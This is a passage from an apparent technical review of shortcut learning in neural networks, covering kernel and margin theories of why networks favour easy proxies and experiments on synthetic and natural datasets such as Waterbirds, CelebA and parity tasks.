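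The kernel and the data together determine a set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, each of which assigns a number to every input. With a squared-error loss, the network learns these patterns independently, and faster when their eigenvalues are larger. The unlearned part of a pattern shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−ηλt</sup>, where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and *t* the training time. The delta-rule example has two such patterns. The enlarged weak cue dominates one, which has an eigenvalue of 16.1, and the strong cue dominates the other, which has an eigenvalue of 0.89. The unlearned part halves about every 43 examples for the weak cue's pattern and about every 780 for the strong cue's.

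### Signal size against reliability

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to ask whether availability still matters after training. They analysed two-layer networks trained on their two graded features, where a larger μ<sub>i</sub> makes feature *i* more reliable and a factor a<sub>i</sub> multiplies its signal. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's scale. A network that is more sensitive to the feature with the larger scale has an availability bias.

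They proved that linear networks have no such bias. A linear network's kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue on these data. Rescaling a feature can only multiply that pattern by a constant, which the measure ignores, so the sensitivity to both features is the same.

Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have two patterns. One of them changes sign with the label and the other does not, and rescaling a feature changes the proportions in which they mix. The direction of the bias is the sign of

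(a<sub>1</sub>²μ<sub>1</sub>² − a<sub>2</sub>²μ<sub>2</sub>²)(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>)

where a positive value means a bias towards the feature with the larger signal. Put more simply, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of *a* and μ. If the features are equally reliable, this is always the one with the larger signal.

Consider a proxy with a reliability of 80% (μ = 0.84) and an intended feature with a reliability of 90% (μ = 1.28). The proxy prevails once its signal is more than 1.28 / 0.84 = 1.52 times as large. If its signal is larger by less than that, the expression is negative and the network still depends more on the intended feature. The same calculation for other proxies, with the intended feature kept at 90%, gives:

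| Proxy's reliability | Proxy's μ | Signal ratio above which the proxy prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.06 |

These thresholds are approximate. To solve the equations, Hermann and colleagues assumed that the features hardly vary within each label and replaced the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. If the features hardly varied, both would predict the label correctly almost all the time. A μ of 0.84 corresponds to a reliability of 80% only if the standard deviation is 1, so the figure of 1.52 extrapolates beyond the conditions of the proof. The formula also omits the correlation between the features, which affects how much weight the best classifier gives each of them. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, so the difference is minute for a small change in scale. The theorem therefore gives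 the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

The finding that linear networks show no bias depends on using the sensitivity measure. Under the same assumptions, a linear network learns a function proportional to a<sub>1</sub>²μ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>²μ<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the features before scaling, so a larger signal receives more weight. When features vary within each label, long enough training removes this advantage, as in the delta-rule example. That example is the better reason to expect little availability bias in linear models, and the paper's experiments are consistent with it.

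### Gradient starvation

The kernel theorem concerns the result of training. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how, during training, an easy feature can keep a network from learning others. This process depends on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

With two labels, an example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the model is right and large when the model is also confident. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the output has size 1 / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>), where *m* is the margin. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once an easy feature has given most examples a margin of 5, they provide almost no gradient for learning other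 features, however reliable.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a class where every example shows one feature and only some show another. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues instead define starvation by its effect on the trained network. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker in very wide networks trained on two classes with a penalty on large weights, when the features occur together in some examples but not all. But as Hermann and colleagues point out, this definition of strength combines reliability with availability, so the theorem can't separate their effects.

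A small experiment in the same paper shows that a slight change in the data can determine whether starvation occurs. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could no longer separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Longer training, other optimisers and standard methods against overfitting did not produce the curved boundary in the separable case.

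*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports a similar result for pictures made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck, and each half predicted the label perfectly. When Yunis swapped the digits in the test pictures, a trained network got nearly all of them wrong, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser designed to make better use of weaker features, did not change this.

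To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. They tested it on the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

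Spectral decoupling does not stop a network from learning the proxy. In an experiment with coloured digits, where the test reversed the usual link between colour and label, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 24% to 68%, although tuning all methods on the test data makes the absolute figures optimistic. When only the colours were left in the images, networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The network trained with it made less confident predictions from colour, so shape could override colour when the digits were present.

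### The preference for large margins

Gradient starvation explains less when the proxy has exceptions. Examples on which the proxy is wrong have negative margins, so their gradients stay large and could be expected to move the weights towards the intended feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can fit the exceptions with noise instead.

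In one experiment with synthetic data, the intended feature was always right and had a size of 1. The proxy was right for 90% of the training examples and had a size of 10, and another 298 inputs were noise. A linear model trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the proxy was right only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data, although the intended feature alone would have given a perfect score.

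Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging a linear model's weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This preference for small weights, which was absent from the delta-rule example, favours a proxy with a large signal.

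A model that uses only the intended feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The proxy needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum, but it gets the exceptions wrong. Small weights on the noise inputs can correct these errors. Each exception has its own random pattern of noise inputs, and adding a small multiple of that pattern to the weights raises that example's margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs, *d*. The margins of other examples shift much less, by an amount roughly proportional to √d. For example, with 3,000 noise inputs and 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples, a combination of proxy and noise can reach the required margins with a sum of squares well under 0.1.

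Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution will very probably depend more on the proxy than on the intended feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough noise inputs for each exception, and the proxy's signal is large enough. This can happen even in a model with fewer weights than training examples, where developers would not usually worry about memorisation. The Waterbirds networks may have memorised their mismatched training pictures in the same way.

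A classifier that uses only a perfect feature gives every example the same margin. Conversely, Puli and colleagues prove that, on their synthetic data, a linear model with fewer weights than examples uses only the intended feature if it gives every example the same margin. They therefore tested four losses that discourage unnecessarily large margins, including spectral decoupling. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over two runs.

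| Dataset | Ordinary training | Range of the four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Controlling the margin helped on all three datasets but left substantial errors. The improvement on CelebA was much smaller than the one Pezeshki and colleagues found, because ordinary training scored 73% instead of 40%. Puli and colleagues had tuned ordinary training's learning rate and weight penalty on the worst group, and these settings alone could change the score by more than 20 points. Much of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from comparison with a poorly tuned network.

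The success of spectral decoupling doesn't show which theory is right. Puli and colleagues note that it also works in their linear example, as their account predicts, even though that example violates an assumption of the starvation theory. The two processes can also occur together, with starvation limiting what a network learns from ordinary examples while the network uses noise to fit the exceptions.

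### Groups of unequal size

A squared-error loss penalises outputs that overshoot the label, so it does not push margins to keep growing. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) report in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that linear networks trained with this loss can still favour a proxy because of an imbalance between groups in the training data.

Suppose that in 95% of examples a proxy matches the label, +1 or −1, and a second feature is zero. In the other 5%, the second feature matches the label and the proxy is zero. Random noise with the same variance is added to every value. By the formulas of Lim and colleagues, each feature's eigenvalue is the noise variance plus the share of examples in which that feature matches the label, and its final weight is that share divided by the eigenvalue.

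| Variance | Eigenvalue, proxy | Eigenvalue, second feature | Final weight, proxy | Final weight, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The network learns the proxy faster in every row and ends up giving it more weight. But a larger advantage in speed does not mean a larger advantage in final weight. At a variance of 0.01, the network learns the proxy 16 times as fast but gives it only 1.2 times the weight. At a variance of 0.5, it learns the proxy less than three times as fast but gives it about seven times the weight. The variance matters because a weight on the second feature adds noise to every prediction but helps with only 5% of them.

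This preference is compatible with linear networks having no availability bias. Hermann and colleagues varied the size of a feature's signal, whereas here both signals have the same size and only the shares of the training examples differ. The preference comes from the best linear fit to an unbalanced training set, so it reflects the data more than any tendency of gradient descent. Hermann and colleagues also assumed less variation within each label than this example does. They assumed almost none, and in that case the effect of imbalance on the final weights vanishes.

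Margin control does not remove this preference. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the relative weights of the features approach those that squared error produces, and those weights already favour the larger group. Puli and colleagues could guarantee a better outcome because their intended feature was perfect, so a linear model could give every example the same margin. When examples vary randomly around their group's average, no linear model can do this. Intended features in real data are rarely as clean as the one in the synthetic example, which may partly explain why margin control left so many errors on real datasets.

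Lim and colleagues also examined ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on other images. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they inspected the network's predictions to find the labelling rule it seemed to follow. On both datasets, this rule matched the kernel's fastest-learned patterns better than the true labels did. They chose the rule to fit the predictions, so its agreement with them was expected, but its better match to the kernel is informative.

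### When the features themselves change

In the kernel approximation, the patterns a network can learn are fixed from the start, but real networks change what their hidden units respond to during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies this change in a two-layer ReLU network, where the intended feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs and the proxy is a third input.

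At first the weights for both features grow exponentially, but the proxy has a large head start because it correlates with the label by itself. As the proxy's margins grow, the gradient shrinks and the intended feature, an exclusive-or, almost stops growing, much as in gradient starvation. If exceptions to the proxy are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% where the proxy is right and 0% where it is wrong. Without the proxy, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the exclusive-or.

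With more exceptions, the intended feature can recover. In simulations with 100 inputs, it eventually overtook the proxy, and the hidden units divided into some that responded to the proxy and others that responded to the exclusive-or. The network did not completely forget the proxy. For an idealised single unit, the paper derives the rate at which the intended feature grows once the proxy has settled:

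R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ) / λ)

Here λ is the share of exceptions. The growth rate is 0.40 when exceptions make up 10% of examples and 0.014 when they make up 0.1%. Making exceptions a hundred times rarer slows growth by a factor of only about 29, so the network trains on fewer exceptions before the intended feature takes over. As in the description-length calculation, the delay comes mainly from waiting for exceptions to accumulate.

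Batch size may also affect which feature a model relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model training as a game in which each example strengthens either a part of the network that detects the proxy or a part that detects the intended feature. In their model, steps based on the whole dataset favour the proxy, while the randomness of small batches favours the intended feature. But they assume the two parts already exist and do not interact. In the exclusive-or analysis, which also uses batches but requires large ones, the two features do interact, and the model can end up relying on the proxy.

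### Limits for large pretrained models

Most of these theorems assume a linear or very wide network. The exclusive-or analysis allows features to change but covers only one hidden layer. Several theories assume that the main directions of neighbouring layers' weights line up from the start of training. Yunis tested this assumption on networks trained on images, speech and text, and found that the directions did not line up at the start and that the weak alignment that appeared later was mostly temporary.

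Applying the theorems also requires knowing the features in advance. An experimenter who builds a dataset can set each feature's signal size and reliability, but nobody has a list of these values for a language model's training text. To apply the formula of Hermann and colleagues to a feature such as honesty, someone must first find how the model represents it and measure the size of its signal.

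Pretraining also changes the starting point. A network with random initial weights may extract colour much more easily than shape, while a pretrained one may represent both equally well before training on the new task. The relevant signal sizes are those inside the network, which may differ greatly from those in the input. Researchers can estimate availability in a pretrained network, as the ResNet-18 measurements show, but only for a labelling rule they have already identified.

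The max-margin result also applies only to training that continues after the model has fitted every example. Language model pretraining usually stops far short of this, so results about early training may be more relevant to it. Fine-tuning on a small dataset, with many passes through the same examples, comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Even then, the theorem for linear models gives no threshold that a developer could use to predict whether a model will rely on a particular proxy rather than the intended feature.

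## Experiments that set reliability and ease of extraction by hand

Experimenters can test these theories on data they build themselves. They choose two or more features, decide how often each agrees with the label and how hard each is to extract, and train a network on the resulting data. Then they test the network on inputs where the features disagree, or where they have replaced one feature with random values, to see which feature its answers depend on.

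*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present. The network also used the high-level cue once the experimenters had added false low-level patterns. The paper suggests that the network favoured the low-level cue because it could learn that cue in far fewer passes through the data. The experiment did not test whether ease of extraction could outweigh reliability.

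### An easy feature against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, set ease of extraction against reliability. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half a hard one, the exclusive-or of two digits. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its use of each feature on inputs where the other feature carried no information about the label.

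When the easy feature was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network shifted towards it, and already preferred it at 80% reliability. The two features' errors were independent, so this is the two-cue example from the first section. The best rule in that example ignores the 80% cue, so the network's preference had no statistical justification.

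The 256 examples contain enough information to find the exclusive-or. There are 120 ways to choose two digits from 16. For a wrong pair, the exclusive-or matches about 128 of the 256 labels, give or take 8, while for the right pair it matches about 230. A program that tried every pair would find the right one immediately, so the shortage of data was a problem only for the way the network learned.

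Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to predict, before training, which feature a network would rely on. They used a linear decoder, a simple classifier fitted to read a feature from a network's internal activity. In a network with random weights, it read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one no better than chance. In two untrained image networks, shown pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. After training on pictures where colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to decode than texture. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

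This measure of availability doesn't depend on which feature the network later relies on, so it avoids the circularity described in the first section. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two pairs of picture features and one pair of binary ones. And the picture experiments measured what a decoder could read from the network, but a network can represent a feature without basing its answers on it.

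### Features that are equally reliable

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made four cues equally reliable. In their training pictures of simple objects, colour, scale, shape and orientation varied together, so each cue alone determined the label. The test pictures contained all the other combinations. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects each had a different label in training, the label a network gives to a small blue triangle shows which cue it follows.

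The experimenters trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each ten times from different random weights. All three kinds relied on colour for nearly every test picture. When colour was removed as a cue, scale became the dominant one. The experimenters also took networks that already used another cue, randomly changed their weights and trained them again. The larger the changes, the more often the retrained networks used colour.

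To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of one convolutional network that could fit the labels for each cue. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which networks relied on the cues, from colour most to orientation least. Parameter count is a rough measure of description length, so the match supports the argument that networks tend to rely on cues with short descriptions.

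The order may depend on the values the experimenters chose. They used colours as different as red and blue but divided orientation into adjoining intervals, so two almost identical angles could belong to different classes. Colour might have ranked lower if they had used three neighbouring shades of red. In a second test with photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age. None of the three cues accounted for all the answers, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled feature.

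In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard image networks on 50,000 two-part pictures like those Yunis used, with a digit above a vehicle. Replacing the digits in the test pictures with random ones reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Replacing the vehicles changed neither their answers nor their confidence, although one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. If the vehicle gives the correct label, such a network is therefore confidently wrong when the digit disagrees with it.

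### A small loss in reliability

Shah and colleagues also tested whether networks would ignore harder but more reliable features. Each input contained 50 numbers. The first was positive for one label and negative for the other, except in 10% of examples, where it was close to zero and carried no information. A rule based on its sign was therefore right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two labels, so a network had to locate six boundaries to use it.

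After training on 40,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the experimenters randomised the first number, but randomising all 49 others made no difference. When the experimenters removed the first number from the data, the same kinds of network reached 100%. Including the first number had therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, even though it was informative, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not prevent this.

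The first number was close to zero in all the doubtful cases, so the networks could have recognised them. Instead, they fitted most of the doubtful training cases (training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%) without learning anything that helped with new ones.

We can't tell from the description-length formula whether more data would have helped. A model that uses only the first number is uncertain by one bit on a tenth of the examples, which adds up to 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. If a banded feature takes these networks over 4,000 bits more to learn than the first number does, a learner that minimises the total description length should still prefer the first number. The difference could be that large even though the networks could learn the banded features by themselves from the same amount of data, because a feature can take many thousands of bits to learn and still be learnable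 from 40,000 examples.

### Varying reliability and signal size separately

In these experiments, the easy feature differed in kind from the hard one. Hermann and colleagues instead used two features of the same kind and changed only the size of their signals. They started from the two graded features described in the first section, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the proxy and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the intended feature, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

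x = α<sub>s</sub> z<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> z<sub>c</sub> w<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are random directions, and the factors α set the signal sizes. The intended feature was always 90% reliable. The experimenters varied the proxy's reliability up to that level, and the ratio α<sub>s</sub>/α<sub>c</sub> from 1 upwards.

After training on 3,200 examples, they tested each network on 900 combinations of the two features, spread evenly over a grid. The network's reliance on the proxy is

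reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z<sub>s</sub>)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z<sub>c</sub>)| )

where *n* is the number of test inputs and *ŷ* is the predicted label, coded as 1 or 0. The score is +1 for a network that follows only the proxy, −1 for one that follows only the intended feature and 0 for one that follows both equally. Subtracting the best classifier's score gives the shortcut bias.

A network can have a positive shortcut bias and still rely more on the intended feature than on the proxy. When the proxy's reliability is 85% and the correlation between the features is 0.6, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 then has a reliance of about −0.17, so it relies slightly more on the intended feature. Its bias would have to exceed about 0.67 for it to rely more on the proxy.

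When both features were 90% reliable, eight-layer networks favoured the one with the larger signal. If its signal was large enough relative to the other's, they favoured it even when it was less reliable. Changing the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8 gave similar results. In another experiment, the signals were equally large, but the intended feature had passed through several layers of a random network, which made it harder to recover. This also increased the bias towards the proxy.

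The experimenters then varied the network. With a signal ratio of 64 and a proxy reliability of 85%, shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. With a ratio of 32 and equal reliabilities, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than networks with linear units. Networks with a single hidden layer showed the same contrast, and the linear ones were relatively unbiased, as the kernel theorems predict. These experiments confirm the direction of the effect but are a weak test of the predicted threshold, which under the kernel formula is a ratio of only 1.24 for a proxy that is 85% reliable.

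It is unclear whether longer training would have removed the bias, because each network passed through its data 100 times and the experimenters did not systematically vary this number. In the delta-rule example, a linear model also starts by following the enlarged cue and only later corrects itself. The linear networks ended up with little bias here, so they probably trained long enough to make this correction. Nonlinear networks may need more time, but the contrast suggests that their bias is more than a temporary effect of early training.

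### The same experiment with pictures

To test the idea in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in each picture. The circle's colour encoded the proxy, and the square's colour encoded the intended feature. The circle covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. The image network ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less reliable than the square's. Size may be one reason why networks rely on backgrounds in photographs of animals, since the background usually covers more of the picture than the animal does.

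They then trained ResNet-18 on subsets of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label in 99% of pictures and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose sharply on test pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. The accuracy of the best classifier for the same reliabilities would have changed far less. Results were similar for celebrity photographs from CelebA, where the label was "attractive" and the non-core feature was whether the person smiled.

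The photographs don't isolate availability as well as the synthetic data do. The comparison with the best classifier accounts only for how often each feature matches the label. A network trained from random weights on 1,200 photographs cannot recognise waterbirds with 99% accuracy, even without misleading backgrounds. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how little the network could learn about birds from so few pictures, and that part would probably shrink with more data.

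Hermann and colleagues tested this more directly by making the background harder to use. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. When the background was harder to use, networks classified more of the pictures with conflicting birds and backgrounds by the bird, although the background was as reliable as before. The effect also appeared when they trained only the last layer of a larger network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds but did not remove it.

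### Parity features and the amount of data

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied reliability and difficulty over a wider range and also varied the amount of data. Each feature was the parity of some digits in a binary string, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. (The exclusive-or is the parity of two digits.) Only half the digits in the string counted, and the network had to learn which ones. There are 70 ways to choose 4 digits from 8 but 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, so a longer string makes the feature harder to learn. Knowing all but one of the relevant digits doesn't help predict the label, so a network has few partial successes to build on.

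Paren compared a simple feed-forward network with a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. When each dataset contained a single feature, lower reliability hurt the transformer less than the feed-forward network, and longer strings hurt it more. The feed-forward network could learn longer strings, especially with more data, but often memorised the errors when the feature was unreliable. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had earlier found a similar contrast between transformers and LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. Transformers learned the parity of 4 digits out of 40, while LSTMs memorised the training data. When the task was the parity of all 40 digits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled.

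Paren acknowledges that the comparison between architectures isn't fair. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting. It was also trained with a different learning rate and stronger measures against overfitting, and those measures may explain some of its tolerance for noise.

In tests with two features, one had a string of 8 digits and was 85% reliable. The other's string varied from 6 to 12 digits, and its reliability from 50% to 100%. Paren arranged the errors so that the less reliable feature was wrong whenever the more reliable one was, so a network gained nothing by combining them. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures used the more reliable feature in every case. The transformer needed more training steps as the training set grew.

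Another test combined five easy features, each with a reliability of 60%, and one perfect but harder feature. A majority vote of the easy features is right about 68% of the time, so a network that votes this way and doesn't use the perfect feature gets almost a third of examples wrong. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but they had difficulty using the perfect feature once its string reached 10 digits, or 14 digits if each easy feature had only 2 digits. When the data contained only a perfect feature, both could learn 16-digit strings from as many examples in a tenth of the training steps.

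The easy features therefore seem to have made the perfect one harder to learn, but perhaps not only by offering a shortcut. They also added digits that a network had to rule out as parts of the perfect feature. That would explain why the easiest features, with 2 digits each, did the least harm, when they should have done the most if the shortcut were the only cause.

### Where more data does not help

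More data can make results worse if training time doesn't increase with it. The table shows the accuracy of Paren's transformer on new examples of a perfect feature with 18 digits. In one column the model always trained for 10,000 steps, and in the other the number of steps was proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|
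| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |

At 8,000 examples the two settings are the same, so the gap between 76% and 71% shows roughly how much results vary between runs. With a fixed number of steps and 80,000 examples, the transformer performed at chance even on its training data. It trained on each example only about 32 times, compared with 320 times with 8,000 examples. When the data also contain an easy proxy, a transformer may therefore rely on the proxy for longer if the dataset is large and repeated few times. In the test with six features, fresh examples at every step improved the feed-forward network but often made the transformer worse.

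More data also doesn't help when the intended feature is noisy. In *Trapped by simplicity*, which Paren builds on, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from clean binary strings, then randomly flipped some digits before showing the strings to a network. Transformers could still learn the parity or majority of a few digits and apply it correctly to clean strings. But for most of 3,200 randomly chosen functions of a few digits, they failed on clean strings, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

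Suppose, for example, that the label is "yes" only if three digits are all 1, which is true of one string in eight, and that noise then flips each digit 30% of the time. If a noisy string is 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The best answer is therefore "no" for every noisy string, which is right 87.5% of the time, while the true rule is right only 84% of the time. A network that learns this task as well as possible will get every "yes" wrong on clean strings, however much noisy data it is trained on.

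In these cases the simpler rule is the better one for the training data, so the failure doesn't show a bias in the network. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the true rule and a much simpler one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of digits in a string that would change the answer if flipped. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule. When the experimenters added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the term's strength was close to the right value. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, in their case because they memorised the training data. The effect requires quite high noise, and the experimenters tested only independent flips.

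More data of the same kind also cannot help against a proxy that never fails in training, such as the digits above the vehicles or the colours of the shapes.

### How long the preference lasts

When the proxy does fail, the experiments have conflicting results on whether networks eventually stop relying on it. The table gives the approximate number of training examples where the harder feature gives the right answer but a rule based on the easier feature or features does not.

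| Experiment | Training examples | Examples that favour the harder feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen, easy feature at 80% | 256 | 46 | preferred the easier feature |
| Shah and colleagues, easy feature at 95% | 40,000 | 2,000 | used only the easier feature |
| Paren, five easy features at 60% | 8,000 | 2,500 | often missed the harder feature |
| Paren, two features | 80,000 | at least 4,000 | used the more reliable feature |

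These counts fit the idea that a model needs enough contradicting examples before it stops relying on a proxy, but they don't establish a common threshold. The harder features differed in difficulty, and Shah and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, while Paren used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

The choice of optimiser can strongly affect which features a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained networks on data with a complex, perfectly reliable feature and a simple, less reliable one. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the complex one and were more accurate on test data. Shah and colleagues found that networks used only the easiest feature whichever optimiser they tried, but all the features in their experiments were perfectly reliable. A better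 optimiser may help only when the proxy makes errors that the network can learn from.

A network may keep using an easy feature even after it learns a harder one. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the easy feature was only 65% reliable. The network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the harder feature, an exclusive-or, but its use of the easy feature did not fall to chance. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks form separate parts for the proxy and the intended feature, and that the proxy's part remains after the network fully learns the intended feature. Networks also learn the intended feature more slowly when the proxy is simpler or more reliable.

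The preference for easy features comes partly from too little data or training, and in Paren's two-feature tests it disappeared with more of both. It is more likely to last when the proxy rarely fails, when the optimiser makes slow progress on the harder feature, or when the training data favour a simpler rule.

### What hand-built features leave out

Each experiment defines difficulty differently: as the need for a nonlinear computation, the number of boundaries, the number of parameters, the size of the signal or the length of a string. Nobody knows how to convert one of these measures into another, or how to place a natural feature on any of them. The experiments show that a signal ratio of 64 can outweigh a small difference in reliability, but we can't tell from them whether the difference in difficulty between detecting a lake and detecting a duck's beak is closer to a ratio of 64 or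 a ratio of 2.

Most of these datasets also keep the features separate. Each parity feature is encoded in its own digits, and the experimenter can randomise one half of a picture without changing the other. Natural features overlap, and complex ones often build on simple ones. A network that learns edges and colours first may use them to recognise a bird, so an easy feature can help the network learn the intended one as well as compete with it. Paren's tests exclude such help by design.

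Results from small tasks may not carry over to language models either. Yunis trained groups of networks to represent the same examples differently, so that together they would pick up more features. In image classification, this clearly improved on groups of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, but none of the versions Yunis tried did so in language modelling.

For a pretrained model, an experimenter can set a cue's reliability by hand but not its availability, which depends on what the model has already learned. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds irrelevant cues to the training questions of agents that can call tools such as web search. One cue is a tag that resembles a reference to a web index, and another is the word "reference" in brackets. Neither indicates whether the agent needs a tool, but the model may already associate both with searching. The experimenters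 can choose cues with stronger or weaker associations, but they would have to measure each association in the model to know how available the cue is.

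## What trained image, language and reward models rely on

Researchers don't control the reliability or signal size of features in natural data, so they have to estimate both. They can estimate a proxy's reliability by counting how often it agrees with the label, once someone has recorded whether the proxy is present in each example. They can estimate its availability by fitting a decoder to a network's internal activity. The best possible classifier is unknown, because nobody can list everything in a photograph or an essay that might help predict its label. Researchers therefore can't calculate shortcut bias by subtraction, the way Hermann and colleagues did with synthetic data.

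This makes it hard to tell whether a model uses a proxy because it is easy or because it predicts well. Suppose chest X-rays come in equal numbers from two hospitals, each of which prints its own marker on them. At one hospital 60% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the other 10% do. Guessing from the marker alone is right 75% of the time, and the best classifier uses both the marker and the lungs. Suppose also that a certain shadow is three times as common in lungs with pneumonia as in lungs without it. A patient with the shadow then has an 82% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 25% chance at the second. A network that gives these different probabilities for identical lungs has no shortcut bias, but it may fail badly at a third hospital.

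### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known claim about natural images is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, recognise objects mainly by surface texture, while people go by shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made this claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). Their conflict test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture's category in 70–80% of these pictures.

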